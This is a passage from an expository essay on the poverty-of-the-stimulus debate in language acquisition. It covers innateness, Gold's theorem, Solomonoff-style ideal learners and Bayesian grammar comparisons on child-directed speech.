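Dupre proposes that a trait is innate to the extent that we can explain its structure without mentioning information extracted from the environment. This makes innateness a matter of degree. R, for example, takes one of 26 letters from its input, which is about 4.7 bits of information, and supplies the repetition itself. Innateness also depends on what we are trying to explain. A child's surroundings explain why she speaks English and not Korean, but they may not explain why her language groups words into phrases.

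Dupre accepts the awkward consequence that some effects of brain damage are partly innate. A blow to the head explains why someone became antisocial at all, but only the organisation of the brain explains why such a blow makes people aggressive rather than placid.

This definition is the most useful of the four for judging rational models, because it matches their division between prior and evidence. An innate constraint is an inductive bias that the learner has not extracted from its environment, and it helps to explain what the learner comes to believe only if the evidence has not outweighed it. A prior of 100 to 1 in favour of the larger of two languages hardly matters after twenty sentences from the smaller one, but the preference for green over grue matters until the date in grue's definition has arrived.

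The definition also limits what we can learn by counting the decisive questions children hear. Dupre holds that what matters is whether children use the evidence, so a child might hear 750 decisive questions and still get the structural rule from an innate bias. Stronger evidence for innateness comes from children whose language has a structure that nobody around them could have supplied. Goldin-Meadow and Feldman (1977) studied deaf children in homes where nobody signed and found that the gestures these children made up had some of the structural features of language.

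Mistakes can be informative in the same way. "Ted did not order pasta or sushi" normally means in English that he ordered neither. The corresponding Mandarin sentence normally means that he ordered at most one of them. In experiments that Dupre cites, children learning Mandarin started with the English interpretation, which they can't have picked up from the adults around them. This suggests a bias towards interpretations that are true in fewer situations. But the bias may not be universal, since children learning Korean seem to choose between the two meanings at random, and it may not be linguistic, since the size principle also favours narrower hypotheses.

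### Thirty switches

From the early 1980s, many nativists described the child's contribution to grammar as a set of *principles and parameters*. Principles hold in every human language. Parameters are two-way choices on which languages differ, such as whether verbs come before or after their objects, or whether a sentence may omit its subject, as Spanish does in "tengo hambre" ("am hungry"). Chomsky compared the child's initial state to a fixed network connected to a box of switches that experience sets.

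Linguists never agreed on how many parameters there are, but 30 independent yes/no parameters would allow 2^30 grammars, or about 1.07 billion. If all of these were equally probable beforehand, the child would need 30 bits of information to pick one, which is less than seven randomly chosen letters contain, and the rest of the grammar would be innate.

In the purest version of the theory, one sentence or a handful can *trigger* a setting. The sentences select a rule that was already available to the child, much as the first letter selects one of R's 26 outputs, rather than serving as examples from which the child builds a rule by generalising. A grammar can therefore vary with the child's surroundings even though nearly all its structure comes from the child.

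Children cannot always infer a setting from a sentence, because many sentences fit more than one. Spanish speakers can also say "yo tengo hambre", with a subject, so a sentence with a subject does not show that a language requires one. Gibson and Wexler (1994) proposed that some switches start in a default position. A child would assume that subjects are compulsory until they heard a sentence without one. But this does not fit the early stage in which children learning English often leave subjects out. A defender of the default would have to attribute these omissions to something other than grammar, such as the effort of producing long sentences.

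Triggering may not be a kind of learning. Rational models cover only inferences from evidence, so they cannot explain the effect of an arbitrary trigger. If hearing a cough made children put verbs before objects, for example, their grammar would depend on experience, but they would not have inferred it from that experience.

Actual proposals are less arbitrary than that. "Tengo hambre" is impossible in a language that requires subjects, so an ideal learner deciding whether its language requires them would also switch settings after hearing it once. The two accounts make different predictions when the evidence includes exceptions, such as the English sentences "Looks like rain" and "Can't complain". A child who switched settings at the first such sentence would end up with the wrong grammar, whereas an ideal learner that allowed for exceptions would weigh them against thousands of sentences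 with subjects. In Charles Yang's version of the theory, the child gradually shifts probability towards the settings that fit the sentences they hear, which is much closer to learning than to triggering.

A rational model could predict the right grammar and still be wrong about how the child arrived at it. Natural selection might have produced a learning mechanism whose triggers happen to be good evidence. The model would then explain why the mechanism works well without describing any inference the child makes.

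Parameters have lost favour for other reasons too. Languages differ in so many small ways that linguists had to keep adding parameters. English allows both "I gave Maria the ball" and "I gave the ball to Maria", but not "\*I sacrificed God a lamb". It is hard to believe that every such class of verbs has its own innate option, and Dupre concludes that children must learn these patterns from what they hear. It is also hard to see what evolutionary advantage our ancestors would have gained from an inborn choice between two positions for the verb. Chomsky's later theory, the Minimalist Program, tries to assume very little that is specific to language, chiefly an operation called Merge that combines two expressions into a larger one.

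### Do Bayesian models build the answer in?

A Bayesian learner selects from a set of hypotheses that the modeller defines in advance. Dupre argues that empiricists who use such models have conceded the main point to nativists, because a ready-made space of grammars is innate knowledge of language.

Fodor had made a more sweeping version of this complaint in 1975. To learn from examples that a new word means "red and triangular", someone must test the hypothesis that it applies to things that are red and triangular, which they can't do without already having the concepts of red and of triangular. Testing the hypothesis gives them a new belief but no new basic concept. Fodor granted that people can build complex concepts out of simpler ones, but he thought that hardly any concept expressed by a single word can be broken down this way. He concluded that nearly all of these single-word concepts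 are innate, including the concept of a carburettor. By the estimates Gross and Rey cite, that would be between 50,000 and 250,000 concepts.

In 2008 Fodor went further and argued that nobody can learn any concept, simple or complex, because a learner must already have a concept in mind to test a hypothesis about it. He no longer inferred that all concepts were innate, since people might acquire them without learning them, through brute-causal processes. If he is right, a rational model can at best explain how children choose among grammars they can already represent, not how they come to have a grammar in mind.

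Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Learning Matters*, reply with the example of a dancer who learns a complicated Scottish dance by watching others perform it. She forms an idea of the sequence of steps, notices mistakes, corrects them and watches again. Eventually she is missing only one step, and when she spots it she is certain of the whole sequence before she has put it together in her mind. She had all her evidence before she had the finished concept, so she did not need the concept to gather it. This explanation works for concepts made of familiar parts. A child could assemble the structural rule in the same way if it already had some notion of a main clause and an auxiliary, but we still have to ask where these notions came from.

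Perfors answers Fodor by distinguishing two hypothesis spaces. The *latent* space contains every hypothesis the learner is able to represent, and the *explicit* space contains those it is actually considering. The latent space is like the set of texts that an English typewriter with unlimited paper could produce, which includes *The Tempest* but not a poem in Russian or a painting by Vermeer. The explicit space is like the pages that someone has typed. A learner can test only explicit hypotheses, just as one can read, edit or burn only pages that have been typed. Learning includes both coming up with a hypothesis and testing it.

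On this view, nothing enters the latent space from outside. Perfors argues that any process for adding hypotheses would follow some rule, and that rule would define a larger space containing everything the process could add. The only alternative is that new hypotheses appear at random, which nobody would call learning. Fodor is therefore right that people can acquire only concepts their brains can represent, but this is trivial. It does not follow that they already have these concepts in any useful sense.

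This refutes the claim that learning a concept is impossible, and it also weakens Dupre's charge. Machine E can reproduce only the patterns its algorithm can detect, so it too has a latent space fixed in advance, yet Dupre uses it as an example of an empiricist learner. Having a hypothesis space therefore cannot be what makes a learner nativist. That depends on whether the limits of the space have anything to do with language.

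Gross and Rey separate two possibilities that Perfors's latent space does not distinguish. A concept may be *lying in wait*, complete but unused, or the learner may only be able to *express* it by combining other concepts. Dupre's charge is fair against a model that offers the learner two finished rules for questions, one linear and one structural, because the right answer is already lying in wait. But a model that could construct the structural rule from general-purpose parts, along with countless rules that have nothing to do with language, contains the answer only in the sense that it can express it.

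Perfors suggests comparing models by the size of their latent space and the strength of their prior. By this measure, a model with two hypotheses has more built in than a model with millions. Dupre suggests the opposite, that nativists in a sense assume less innate structure because their learner has fewer grammars to consider. Perfors's measure is better for this debate, because halving the number of equally probable hypotheses builds in one bit of information that the learner would otherwise have to get from experience.

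The reply is weakest at the step from the latent hypothesis space to the explicit one. Perfors says that learners generate new hypotheses by manipulating the basic elements that define the space, as a typist presses keys in a new order. But a typewriter with 50 keys can produce about 10^170 different texts of 100 characters, and hardly any of them are worth reading. Something must lead the child to the few rules worth testing. If an inborn preference for rules about phrases does this, the nativist is right, however general the latent space is.

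Modelling an ideal learner can't help decide this, because an ideal learner considers every hypothesis in its space at once, so its latent and explicit spaces are the same. Perfors accepts that a different kind of model is needed to show whether a learner could reach the right hypothesis in a reasonable time, and that the answer depends on where the search begins and how it proceeds.

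## What learning theory proves about learning without correction

The size principle lets a learner abandon an overly permissive grammar without correction, but only if sentences reach the learner in a suitable way. Two lines of mathematical work make this condition precise. One began with E. Mark Gold's *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967) and is famous for a negative result. The other goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction in the 1960s, and its main results are positive. The results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the speech a learner hears.

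### Gold's theorem

Gold treated a language as a set of sentences. The learner receives a *text*, an endless sequence of sentences from one language that includes every sentence of the language at least once, in any order and with any repetitions. After each sentence, the learner guesses which language it is hearing. It *identifies the language in the limit* if from some point on it always makes the same correct guess, though it need not know that it has reached that point. A class of languages is learnable if a single learner can identify every language in the class from any text for that language.

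Gold proved that no learner can do this for a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one. For example, an infinite language might contain "He is old", "He is very old", "He is very very old" and so on, with any number of "very"s. A series of finite languages limits that number. The first allows only "He is old", the second allows up to one "very", the third up to two, and so on. If a learner can identify all of these finite languages, a teacher can mislead it about the infinite one.

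1. The teacher repeats "He is old" until the learner guesses the first language. The learner must do so eventually, because an endless repetition of this sentence is a text for the first language.
2. The teacher adds "He is very old" and alternates the two sentences. Everything the learner has heard so far could be the beginning of a text for the second language, so it must eventually guess that one.
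3. The teacher carries on in this way, adding another "very" each time the learner has caught up.

Every sentence of the infinite language eventually appears, so the whole sequence is a text for that language. But the learner never stops changing its guess. It could avoid this by guessing the infinite language after some number of sentences and keeping that guess. It would then fail whenever the language was finite and the teacher kept repeating the same sentences.

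Correction would solve the problem. In another version of Gold's set-up, an informant presents strings of words and tells the learner whether each is a sentence of the language. The learner can work through a list of all the grammars in the class and guess the first one that fits everything so far. Each wrong grammar ahead of the right one eventually fails on some string, so the learner reaches the right grammar and stays there. Pinker (1979), in *Formal models of language learning*, explains that this works for the *primitive recursive* languages, a very large class that he takes to include all human languages. But from text alone, a learner can identify only one class in the standard hierarchy, the finite languages. Many readers concluded that children, who get little correction, must be born with knowledge that narrows the choice of grammar.

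### What the theorem assumes

*Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) documents how both supporters and critics have misread the theorem. The difficulty it identifies comes from how languages nest inside one another, not from how complicated they are. A learner that always guesses English identifies English at once, so no single language is unlearnable in Gold's sense. Even infinitely many complicated languages are learnable if no two share a sentence. The proof covers every possible rule for turning sentences into guesses, including rules with strong biases or a poor memory.

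Gold's theorem also covers learners that use indirect negative evidence. The philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that children predict what they will hear and take a failed prediction as a sign that their rule is wrong. Johnson replies that such a learner fails on Gold's classes like any other. If the learner rules out a form after 1,000 sentences without it, the teacher can wait longer than that before presenting the form.

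Gold's theorem holds, but it describes a situation very unlike a child's. The learner has to succeed on every text, including those that a hostile teacher has designed to mislead it. In one such text, "goed" is a legitimate past tense of "go", but speakers use it only after a billion uses of "went". Gold also proved that a learner can identify every language that any grammar can generate if the teacher picks each sentence by a primitive recursive function of the time, roughly a simple program that turns the trial number into a sentence. Adults do not talk in either of these ways, but the second result shows that a different assumption about the text can reverse the conclusion.

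Gold also required the learner to find exactly the right set of sentences. Any two native speakers probably disagree about infinitely many sentences, because a difference over one rule affects every sentence that involves it. By Gold's standard, neither has learned the other's language. Pinker reports a 1974 proof by Wharton that a learner can come as close as one likes to any primitive recursive language from text alone.

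Finally, the languages children can consider may not form a class like the one in the proof. In 1980 Dana Angluin found the exact condition a class must meet to be learnable without correction. Each language in the class must contain a finite set of sentences that no smaller language inside it, also from the class, contains in full. Once the learner has heard those sentences, it can guess that language without risking that the true language is a smaller one inside it.

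Every finite class of languages meets Angluin's condition. For each language, and for each smaller language from the class inside it, one can pick a sentence that the smaller one lacks, and these sentences form a finite set. Gold's theorem therefore does not rule out learning when the options are the billion grammars that 30 yes/no parameters allow. But it also does not rule out learning when the options are all the grammars that fit into a million bits of memory, and a limit on memory is not specific to language. The theorem does not show that learners need linguistic biases, or whether any limits they do need are inborn.

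Johnson himself objects that identification in the limit is not what people mean by learning a language. Gold's learner may take any finite amount of time, and there is no limit on how much that time can vary from one text to another. Children finish within a few years, after about 4.28 million sentences by one estimate that Johnson cites. If Gold had set a deadline, hardly any class of languages would have been learnable, because a teacher could repeat a sentence that two languages share until the deadline had passed. But children need only learn in normal surroundings and end up with something close to their parents' language. Success by one standard therefore does not imply success by the other. Johnson compares the theorem to Gödel's proof that no calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic, a result that does not matter to people who use calculators.

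### Sentences drawn at random

If adults do not plan their speech to mislead children, one can treat their sentences as random draws. Horning (1969), in *A Study of Grammatical Inference*, assumed that speakers use a *stochastic grammar*, in which each rule has a probability. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of the rules that produce it. Suppose that speakers add another "very" with probability 0.1 whenever they can. "He is very very old" then has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009, and sentences with three or more "very"s have a combined probability of 0.001. Gold's teacher could hold back these longer sentences for any length of time. The chance that a speaker choosing at random would produce none of them in 10,000 sentences is only about 1 in 22,000.

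Horning's learner starts with a prior over grammars. It goes through them roughly from the most to the least probable, applies Bayes' rule to the sentences it has heard, and guesses the grammar with the highest posterior probability. According to Pinker, Horning showed that such a learner converges on the most probable of the correct grammars. There can be several correct grammars because different grammars can generate the same language.

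This learner needs no correction, but it does need a prior, which nativists can offer. Pinker points out that the procedure closely resembles Chomsky's 1965 proposal, in which the child gives high values to grammars with the basic properties of human languages and little or no weight to others. A nativist who accepts Horning's result has to give up only the claim that correction is necessary.

The result is also fairly narrow. It covers context-free grammars, whose rules apply to a symbol in the same way wherever it occurs. Horning doubted that even very large grammars of this kind could describe a human language, and he called the linguist's task "incredibly more complex" than his own. He treated sentences as independent of one another, whereas in conversation an answer depends on the question before it.

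### A learner that considers every program

Nick Chater, a psychologist, and Paul Vitányi, a computer scientist, drop both restrictions in *‘Ideal learning’ of natural language* (2007). They assume only that a computational process, combined with chance, produces the speech. They model the source as an idealised computer that receives an endless series of coin flips and turns them into sentences, which it writes as a string of 0s and 1s. It can add to this string but never delete anything, just as speakers cannot unsay what they have said. The computer's program determines which sentences can occur and how probable they are, while the coin flips determine which ones actually occur. Sentences can depend on one another in any way that a computer could produce. *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered* (Hsu, Chater and Vitányi, 2013) notes that the speakers could even change to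 another language halfway through.

Let μ(x) be the probability that the source's output begins with the string x. The learner does not know μ. Instead, it considers every program in a *universal* programming language, meaning one that can express any computation. Each program of *l* bits receives the weight 2^−*l*, which is the probability that *l* coin flips would spell it out. The learner's probability for a string is the sum of the weights of all the programs whose output begins with it:

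λ(x) = Σ 2^−l(y), for all programs y whose output begins with x

The learner uses λ to predict what comes next. For example, the probability that x will continue with a 0 is λ(x0) / λ(x).

Short programs contribute most to the sum, so the learner favours strings with a pattern, because short programs can print them. Someone who typed 0s and 1s at random would produce a million repetitions of "10" with a probability of 2^−2,000,000, the same as for any other string of that length. But if a program that prints "10" over and over takes 200 bits, someone typing programs at random would produce it with a probability of 2^−200, so the learner gives the string at least that probability.

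The *Kolmogorov complexity*, K, of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. For a source of speech μ, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that makes the learner's computer behave like the source.

Pinker pointed out that a preference for short grammars would not help in Gold's setting, because a grammar that allows any words in any order can be very short and fits every text. Chater and Vitányi's learner instead favours explanations with a short *description length*, which is the number of bits needed to state a grammar and then encode the sentences using it. The best code for a sentence with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, so a grammar that gives most of its probability to nonsense needs extra bits for every real sentence.

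Chater (2004), in *What can be learned from positive data?*, illustrates this with subject-verb agreement. The rule might take tens or hundreds of bits to state, but it excludes roughly half the sentences the grammar would otherwise allow, such as "\*the cow sing", and so saves about one bit per sentence. After a few hundred sentences at most, the grammar with the rule gives the shorter description.

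This is Bayesian inference measured in bits. Multiplying a prior of 2^−*l* by a likelihood of p corresponds to adding *l* and log₂(1/p). Saving one bit per sentence is the same as odds of 2 to 1 under the size principle.

The number of bits needed to write down a grammar depends on the programming language, just as the length of a rule about emeralds depends on whether one starts with "green" or "grue". The *invariance theorem* limits this dependence. For any two universal languages, the lengths of the shortest programs for an object differ by at most a constant, which is the same for every object. This is because one can translate programs from one language into the other by putting a translator in front of them, and the translator's length doesn't depend on the program. Similarly, a learner whose language contains "grue" has to define "green" only once.

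Chater and Vitányi treat the choice of language as an inductive bias that enough data will overcome, and they expect this bias to be fairly small in many cases. They estimate that the basic machinery of phrase structure grammar and some similar formalisms would take a few hundred bits to define, or thousands at most. Chomsky's theory from the early 1980s would take far more.

### How many errors the learner can make

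In 1978 Solomonoff proved that this learner's predictions converge on those of someone who knows the source. Chater and Vitányi give a proof in four steps.

1. One of the learner's programs imitates the source. Its length is K(μ), so its weight is 2^−K(μ). The learner therefore gives every string x a probability of at least 2^−K(μ) × μ(x).
2. Suppose that the learner and someone who knows the source both encode the speech, each with the code that best fits their own predictions. It follows from the first step that the learner never needs more than K(μ) extra bits, however long the speech continues. The average number of extra bits is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, D, so D ≤ K(μ).
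3. The extra bits for the whole of the speech are the sum of the extra bits for each symbol.
4. Inaccurate predictions cost extra bits. The squared difference between the learner's probability for the next symbol and the true one is at most (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35, times the expected number of extra bits for that symbol.

The expected squared errors over an endless stretch of speech therefore add up to no more than 0.35 × K(μ). If the learner kept making errors of some fixed size, the sum would be infinite, so its expected error must shrink towards zero.

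Chater and Vitányi use the same reasoning to limit overgeneralisation, now counting in words. At each point in the speech, the grammar forbids some words from coming next. Let Δ be the total probability that the learner gives to these forbidden words. That leaves only 1 − Δ for the words that could really occur. The cheapest mistake of this kind is one where the learner gets the relative probabilities of the possible words exactly right, so that each is too low by the same factor of 1 − Δ. Whichever word occurs then costs log₂(1/(1 − Δ)) extra bits, which is at least Δ × log₂ e, or about 1.44 × Δ. Writing ΣΔ for the expected total over all words, we get:

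ΣΔ × log₂ e ≤ D ≤ K(μ)

ΣΔ ≤ K(μ) / log₂ e = K(μ) × ln 2 ≈ 0.69 × K(μ)

Chater and Vitányi print the upper bound as K(μ) / ln 2, or 1.44 × K(μ), and Hsu and colleagues repeat it. Chater and Vitányi appear to have inverted the logarithm in the last step, since 1/log₂ e equals ln 2, not 1/ln 2. The printed bound is still valid, but it is about twice as high as the one the proof gives.

The two languages of 1,000 and 2,000 sentences provide a small test of the bound. The learner began with odds of 100 to 1 against the small language, a prior of 1/101, or 6.66 bits. Before the first sentence, the learner assigns a probability of 0.495 to hearing a sentence that only the large language allows. If the small language is the true one, this probability falls to 0.30 after six sentences and 0.04 after ten. Over an endless series of sentences, these probabilities add up to about 3.6, which is below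 the corrected bound of 6.66 × ln 2, or 4.6. The printed formula gives 9.6.

Nobody knows K(μ) for a human language. If the source took 12.5 million bits to specify (a little over 1.5 megabytes), the bound would allow about 8.7 million errors, or 18 million by the printed formula. A child at the bottom of the range, who hears 6 million words by the age of five, could be wrong about every one without exceeding the bound. At Frank's average of 561,000 words a month, a child would take over fifteen months to hear 8.7 million words.

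The actual number of errors could be far lower. K(μ) includes everything that affects what people say, such as their vocabulary, their favourite topics and the facts they talk about. Much of the learner's excess will come from not knowing these things, but the proof allows for the worst case, in which all of it comes from expecting forbidden words. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the theorem about how many grammatical errors an ideal learner would make during childhood.

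The learner can also underestimate how probable a word is. It never gives a possible sentence a probability of zero, because the program that imitates the source always keeps some weight. But it might give "dogs" such a low probability after "raining cats and" that it effectively excludes the word. Chater and Vitányi count the occasions on which the word that occurs was at least *f* times as probable as the learner estimated. Encoding such a word takes about log₂ *f* extra bits, though savings on other words may offset some of them. Chater and Vitányi prove that the expected number of these occasions is at most K(μ) / log₂(*f*/e), for any *f* greater than e (about 2.72). With *f* = 1,000 and a source of 12.5 million bits, the bound is about 1.5 million occasions.

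If the learner speaks by following its own predictions, it will eventually sound like everyone else, because its probability for a given continuation almost always approaches the true one. It could then hold a plausible conversation but not express thoughts of its own. Hsu and colleagues extend the approach to meaning. A learner that receives sentences paired with their interpretations can learn how the two are related, as a child must with words such as "himself". They assume that children can work out the interpretations from the situation and that the pairs are drawn independently.

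### From the ideal learner to a child

These results refute the claim that learning without correction is impossible in principle. In a textbook, Stephen Crain and Diane Lillo-Martin argue that constraints on grammar must be innate because only negative evidence could teach them. One of their examples is that English allows "Who do you think will win?" but not "\*Who do you think that will win?" Chater and Vitányi's learner would acquire this constraint from positive evidence alone, because it would otherwise keep making prediction errors for ever.

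Chater adds that scientists also have only positive evidence, because they observe what happens but not what could not happen. If having only positive evidence made learning impossible, we would need an inborn "Cosmology Acquisition Device" to explain progress in astronomy.

Chater and Vitányi themselves say it does not follow that children learn language as the ideal learner does. No computer can calculate λ exactly, because there is no general way to tell whether a program that has not yet produced a given string will ever do so. A computer can approximate λ, but Chater and Vitányi leave open whether a learner that relied on approximations would do almost as well as the ideal learner or learn very little from the same speech.

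Later work studied learners that a computer could run. Hsu and Chater (2010), in *The probabilistic analysis of language acquisition*, announced that the exact model behind a wide class of languages can be learned from samples alone. Vitányi and Chater (2017), in *Identification of Probabilities*, set out the conditions for such a result. In the simplest case, the learner has a list of candidate sources, one of which produces the sentences as independent draws. After each sentence, the learner picks the earliest candidate on the list that best matches the frequencies so far, by a suitable criterion. With probability 1, it eventually settles on exactly the right source. Someone who guessed the bias of a fair coin this way would eventually settle on "one half" and never change their mind, even though the gap between the numbers of heads and tails would keep growing and shrinking.

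However, the list cannot contain every source that a computer could simulate, because no program can list them all. Vitányi and Chater claimed too much in an earlier version of the paper, and other researchers responded with a proof that no single learner can identify every computable source. Even when the source is on the list, nobody can say in advance how long the learner will take to identify it.

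The overgeneralisation theorem also assumes error-free speech, because it treats a word as ungrammatical only if it never occurs in that position. Real speakers make slips. If those slips come from a computational process with some randomness, as the rest of speech does, Solomonoff's theorem still applies, and the ideal learner will learn to predict slips about as often as people make them. It would then need another way to distinguish a common slip from a rare but correct sentence.

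The theorems also limit the total error without saying when the errors will occur, and errors on rare sentences add little to that total. Suppose a learner hears "Is the man who" and gives "tall" a probability of one half as the next word, as if the linear rule might be right. If such questions make up one in 100,000 utterances, a child who hears little speech will meet about 15 of them by the age of five. The errors on these would add 7.5 to a total that the bound allows to reach 8.7 million. The learner could therefore stay well within the bound without knowing how to form the questions that Crain and Nakayama asked children to produce.

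When examples are this rare, the choice of coding language matters a great deal. Each decisive question favours the structural rule by 2 to 1 over Freidin's permissive grammar, which lets speakers move any auxiliary, so 15 questions supply 15 bits of evidence. If the permissive grammar is 100 bits shorter in the learner's coding language, the learner will still prefer it at the age of five. Hearing 750 decisive questions would supply 750 bits, more than enough to reverse that preference. If the structural rule is shorter, the learner will prefer it before hearing any questions. The invariance theorem doesn't settle which case applies to children, because a difference of 100 bits can easily fall within the constant it allows. A coding language in which phrases are the basic units might itself be an innate constraint of the kind nativists have in mind, and Solomonoff's theorem would apply equally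 to learners born with and without it.

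## Ideal learners tested on what children hear

Theorems about endless speech cannot show whether a few years of it would be enough. To find out, a modeller has to write down particular grammars and score them on what adults said to a child. Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2010), in *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles*, did this with the recordings of Adam, one of the two children whose transcripts Legate and Yang had searched for decisive questions.

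Perfors and colleagues asked whether an ideal learner could discover that English sentences consist of phrases inside other phrases, without starting out with a preference for that conclusion. They did not try to explain how children learn the question rule. Questions that would decide between possible rules are rare, but many ordinary sentences are evidence about phrases. They therefore think it makes little sense to ask what a learner could conclude about a single rule on its own. The rules of a grammar depend on one another, so plentiful evidence for some of them can settle a choice on which the learner has no direct evidence.

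### Scoring whole grammars

Adults said 25,755 sentences in the recordings, which cover Adam from the age of two years and three months to five years and two months. Perfors and colleagues removed the 4,084 that were ungrammatical or belonged to several complicated types, such as sentences with conjunctions. They replaced each word in the remaining sentences with its class, so "Eagles that are alive can fly" became "noun, complementiser, auxiliary, adjective, auxiliary, verb" (a complementiser is a word like "that" when it introduces a clause). The 21,671 remaining sentences had only 2,336 different patterns, and in the main analysis the learner saw each pattern once.

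The learner could choose among four types of grammar. A *flat* grammar lists the patterns. A *one-state* grammar lets any word class follow any other. A *regular* grammar builds a sentence from left to right, and each of its rules adds a word class and leads to at most one further rule. A *context-free* grammar builds phrases and can use the same phrase in different places. Perfors and colleagues call the first three types linear, because only a context-free grammar has phrases in the linguist's sense.

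If T is a type of grammar, G a grammar of that type and D the data, the learner scores each grammar by

P(G, T | D) ∝ P(D | G) × P(G | T) × P(T)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". P(T) is the same for every type, so the learner has no initial preference for phrases. P(G | T) is the probability that a random process for writing grammars would produce this one. The process has to make more choices to write a longer grammar, so longer grammars are less probable. P(D | G) is the likelihood of the sentences, which depends on the probabilities of the rules needed to produce them.

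The table gives the scores for all 2,336 patterns, converted into bits and rounded to the nearest ten. For the regular and context-free types, the scores are for the best grammar the researchers wrote by hand.

| Type of grammar | Rules | Bits to state the grammar | Bits to encode the sentences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 2,336 | 97,540 | 26,140 | 123,680 |
| One-state | 25 | 370 | 57,860 | 58,230 |
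| Regular | 169 | 3,010 | 37,070 | 40,080 |
| Context-free | 120 | 2,260 | 37,670 | 39,930 |

The context-free grammar scores about 146 bits better overall than the regular one, which makes it more than 10^43 times as probable. It fits the sentences about 600 bits worse, because it also allows many patterns that never appeared in them, but it is about 740 bits shorter. It is shorter because it can use the same rules for a noun phrase with a relative clause in both subjects and objects, while a regular grammar often needs a new set of rules for each position.

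With fewer patterns there is less to gain from reusing rules. When the learner saw only the eight most frequent patterns, the flat list scored best, and with 37 or 67 patterns the one-state grammar did. With 268 or more, a context-free grammar always scored best. Perfors and colleagues also divided the recordings by age, and a context-free grammar already scored best after the first hour, when Adam was two years and three months old. They don't conclude that a child could discover phrases in an hour, since the child would first have to know the class of each word and be able to take in fairly complex sentences.

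The learner identified the right type of grammar from much less speech than it needed to find all the rules of that grammar. This matters to the nativist argument because one reason for thinking that knowledge of phrases must be innate is that children seem to need it before they can learn particular rules. A general principle learned this early could guide a child's later learning much as an innate one would.

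Nobody can search all possible grammars, so a better regular grammar may exist. Perfors and colleagues used a computer to improve their hand-written grammars, which widened the lead to about 450 bits. A program that built regular grammars from scratch did not find a better one. In *Learnability, representation, and language*, Perfors (2008) explains that the hand-written regular grammars were converted rule by rule from a context-free one. This may have put them at a disadvantage, since they inherited categories designed for phrases. The word classes might also favour phrases, because linguists developed them to describe phrases.

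### Questions the learner had never heard

Perfors and colleagues then tested the grammars on "Can eagles that are alive fly?", a question whose pattern does not occur in the data. Both of their context-free grammars allowed it. The data contained simple questions such as "Can eagles fly?", so the grammars had a rule for questions with a noun phrase after the auxiliary. The data also contained statements with relative clauses, so the grammars could treat "eagles that are alive" as a noun phrase.

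None of the regular grammars allowed the question. The largest had rules for subjects with relative clauses, but only when a verb phrase with its own auxiliary followed. The other two could have allowed it only if the data had contained an infinitive such as "fly" directly after an adjective such as "alive", and it never did. Only the one-state grammar, which allows everything, accepted "\*Are eagles that alive can fly?"

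Although the learner avoided the famous mistake, its context-free grammars still differed greatly from English. The better one accepted 84 of the 191 ungrammatical patterns that the researchers had removed from the data. These errors are partly due to the coarse word classes, which group "can", "do" and "is" together.

### When adults repeat themselves

The ranking reverses if the learner treats all 21,671 sentences as separate pieces of evidence. The best regular grammar then beats the best context-free one by about 14,500 bits, roughly a hundred times the margin in the table. There are more than nine sentences for every pattern, so fit counts for much more, while the number of bits needed to state each grammar stays the same. The context-free grammar's advantage was its shorter length, which is no longer enough to make up for its worse fit.

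A good reason not to count every repetition is that someone who says "How's it going?" for the hundredth time is probably repeating a stored phrase. Perfors and colleagues therefore tried a model in which speakers sometimes build a sentence from the grammar and sometimes reuse an old one. The learner must infer which sentences were newly built, and only those count as evidence for the grammar. The context-free grammar again scored best, by about 430 bits, although the researchers could check only a small fraction of the millions of ways to divide up the sentences this way.

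This assumption matters as much as the prior. A learner that counted every utterance, including repetitions, would conclude from the same recordings that English has no phrases of the relevant kind. Perfors and colleagues suggest that a tendency to set repetitions aside might come from memory rather than from anything specific to language, but they leave the question open. They also predict that people learning an invented language should judge its grammar by the variety of sentences they hear rather than by how often they hear each one.

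### Having phrases and using them

In *Poverty of the Stimulus Revisited*, Berwick, Pietroski, Yankama and Chomsky (2011) object that this work misses the point of the original argument. A child could know every phrase in "The man who is tall is happy" and still form the question by moving the first auxiliary. Conversely, a rule could swap two neighbouring phrases in a sentence with no phrases nested inside others. Whether sentences have nested phrases and whether rules refer to phrases are therefore separate questions, and the model addresses only the first.

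Perfors and colleagues argued that any reasonable learner that has discovered phrases will state its rules in terms of them. Berwick and colleagues reply that a learner without linguistic biases has no grounds for considering rules that ignore phrases unreasonable. They propose comparing four options, made by adding either a rule that moves the first auxiliary or one that respects phrases to both a regular and a context-free grammar. They don't predict the result. Adding such a rule can make a grammar much shorter, but it can also make the grammar allow far too many sentences.

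The recordings of Adam would provide little evidence for this comparison, since Legate and Yang found only four decisive questions in them, all with words like "where" and "what". If those four count as evidence, they rule out the first-auxiliary rule for any learner that does not dismiss them as slips. If they don't, the result depends on which rule is shorter in the learner's coding language.

The objection is correct, but it applies only to learners that form questions by rearranging statements. The context-free grammars in the model build questions directly, with a rule such as "auxiliary, noun phrase, verb phrase", so there is no auxiliary to move. The grammars would need extra rules to allow "\*Are eagles that alive can fly?" Perfors and colleagues found that such rules make the grammar longer and worsen its fit, because they predict sentences that never occur. The model therefore explains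 why a learner that builds questions directly would avoid the linear error, but whether children learn this way remains in dispute.

Berwick and colleagues' stronger objection concerns meaning. "Can eagles that fly eat?" can mean "Are eagles that fly able to eat?" but not "Do eagles that can fly eat?", though the second is also a sensible question. Similarly, people don't take "Was the hiker who lost kept walking in circles?" to be about a hiker who was lost, even though that would make much more sense. Speakers know which meanings a sentence can have, but the model only sorts strings of word classes into possible and impossible ones.

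A context-free grammar gives part of an answer. It places "can" beside the phrases "eagles that fly" and "eat", not inside the relative clause. A child who worked out meanings by combining neighbouring phrases would therefore connect "can" with "eat". But the model doesn't include this principle for combining meanings, so a learner would have to get it from another source. The principle may be a general feature of thought or specific to language, and the scores don't help decide which.

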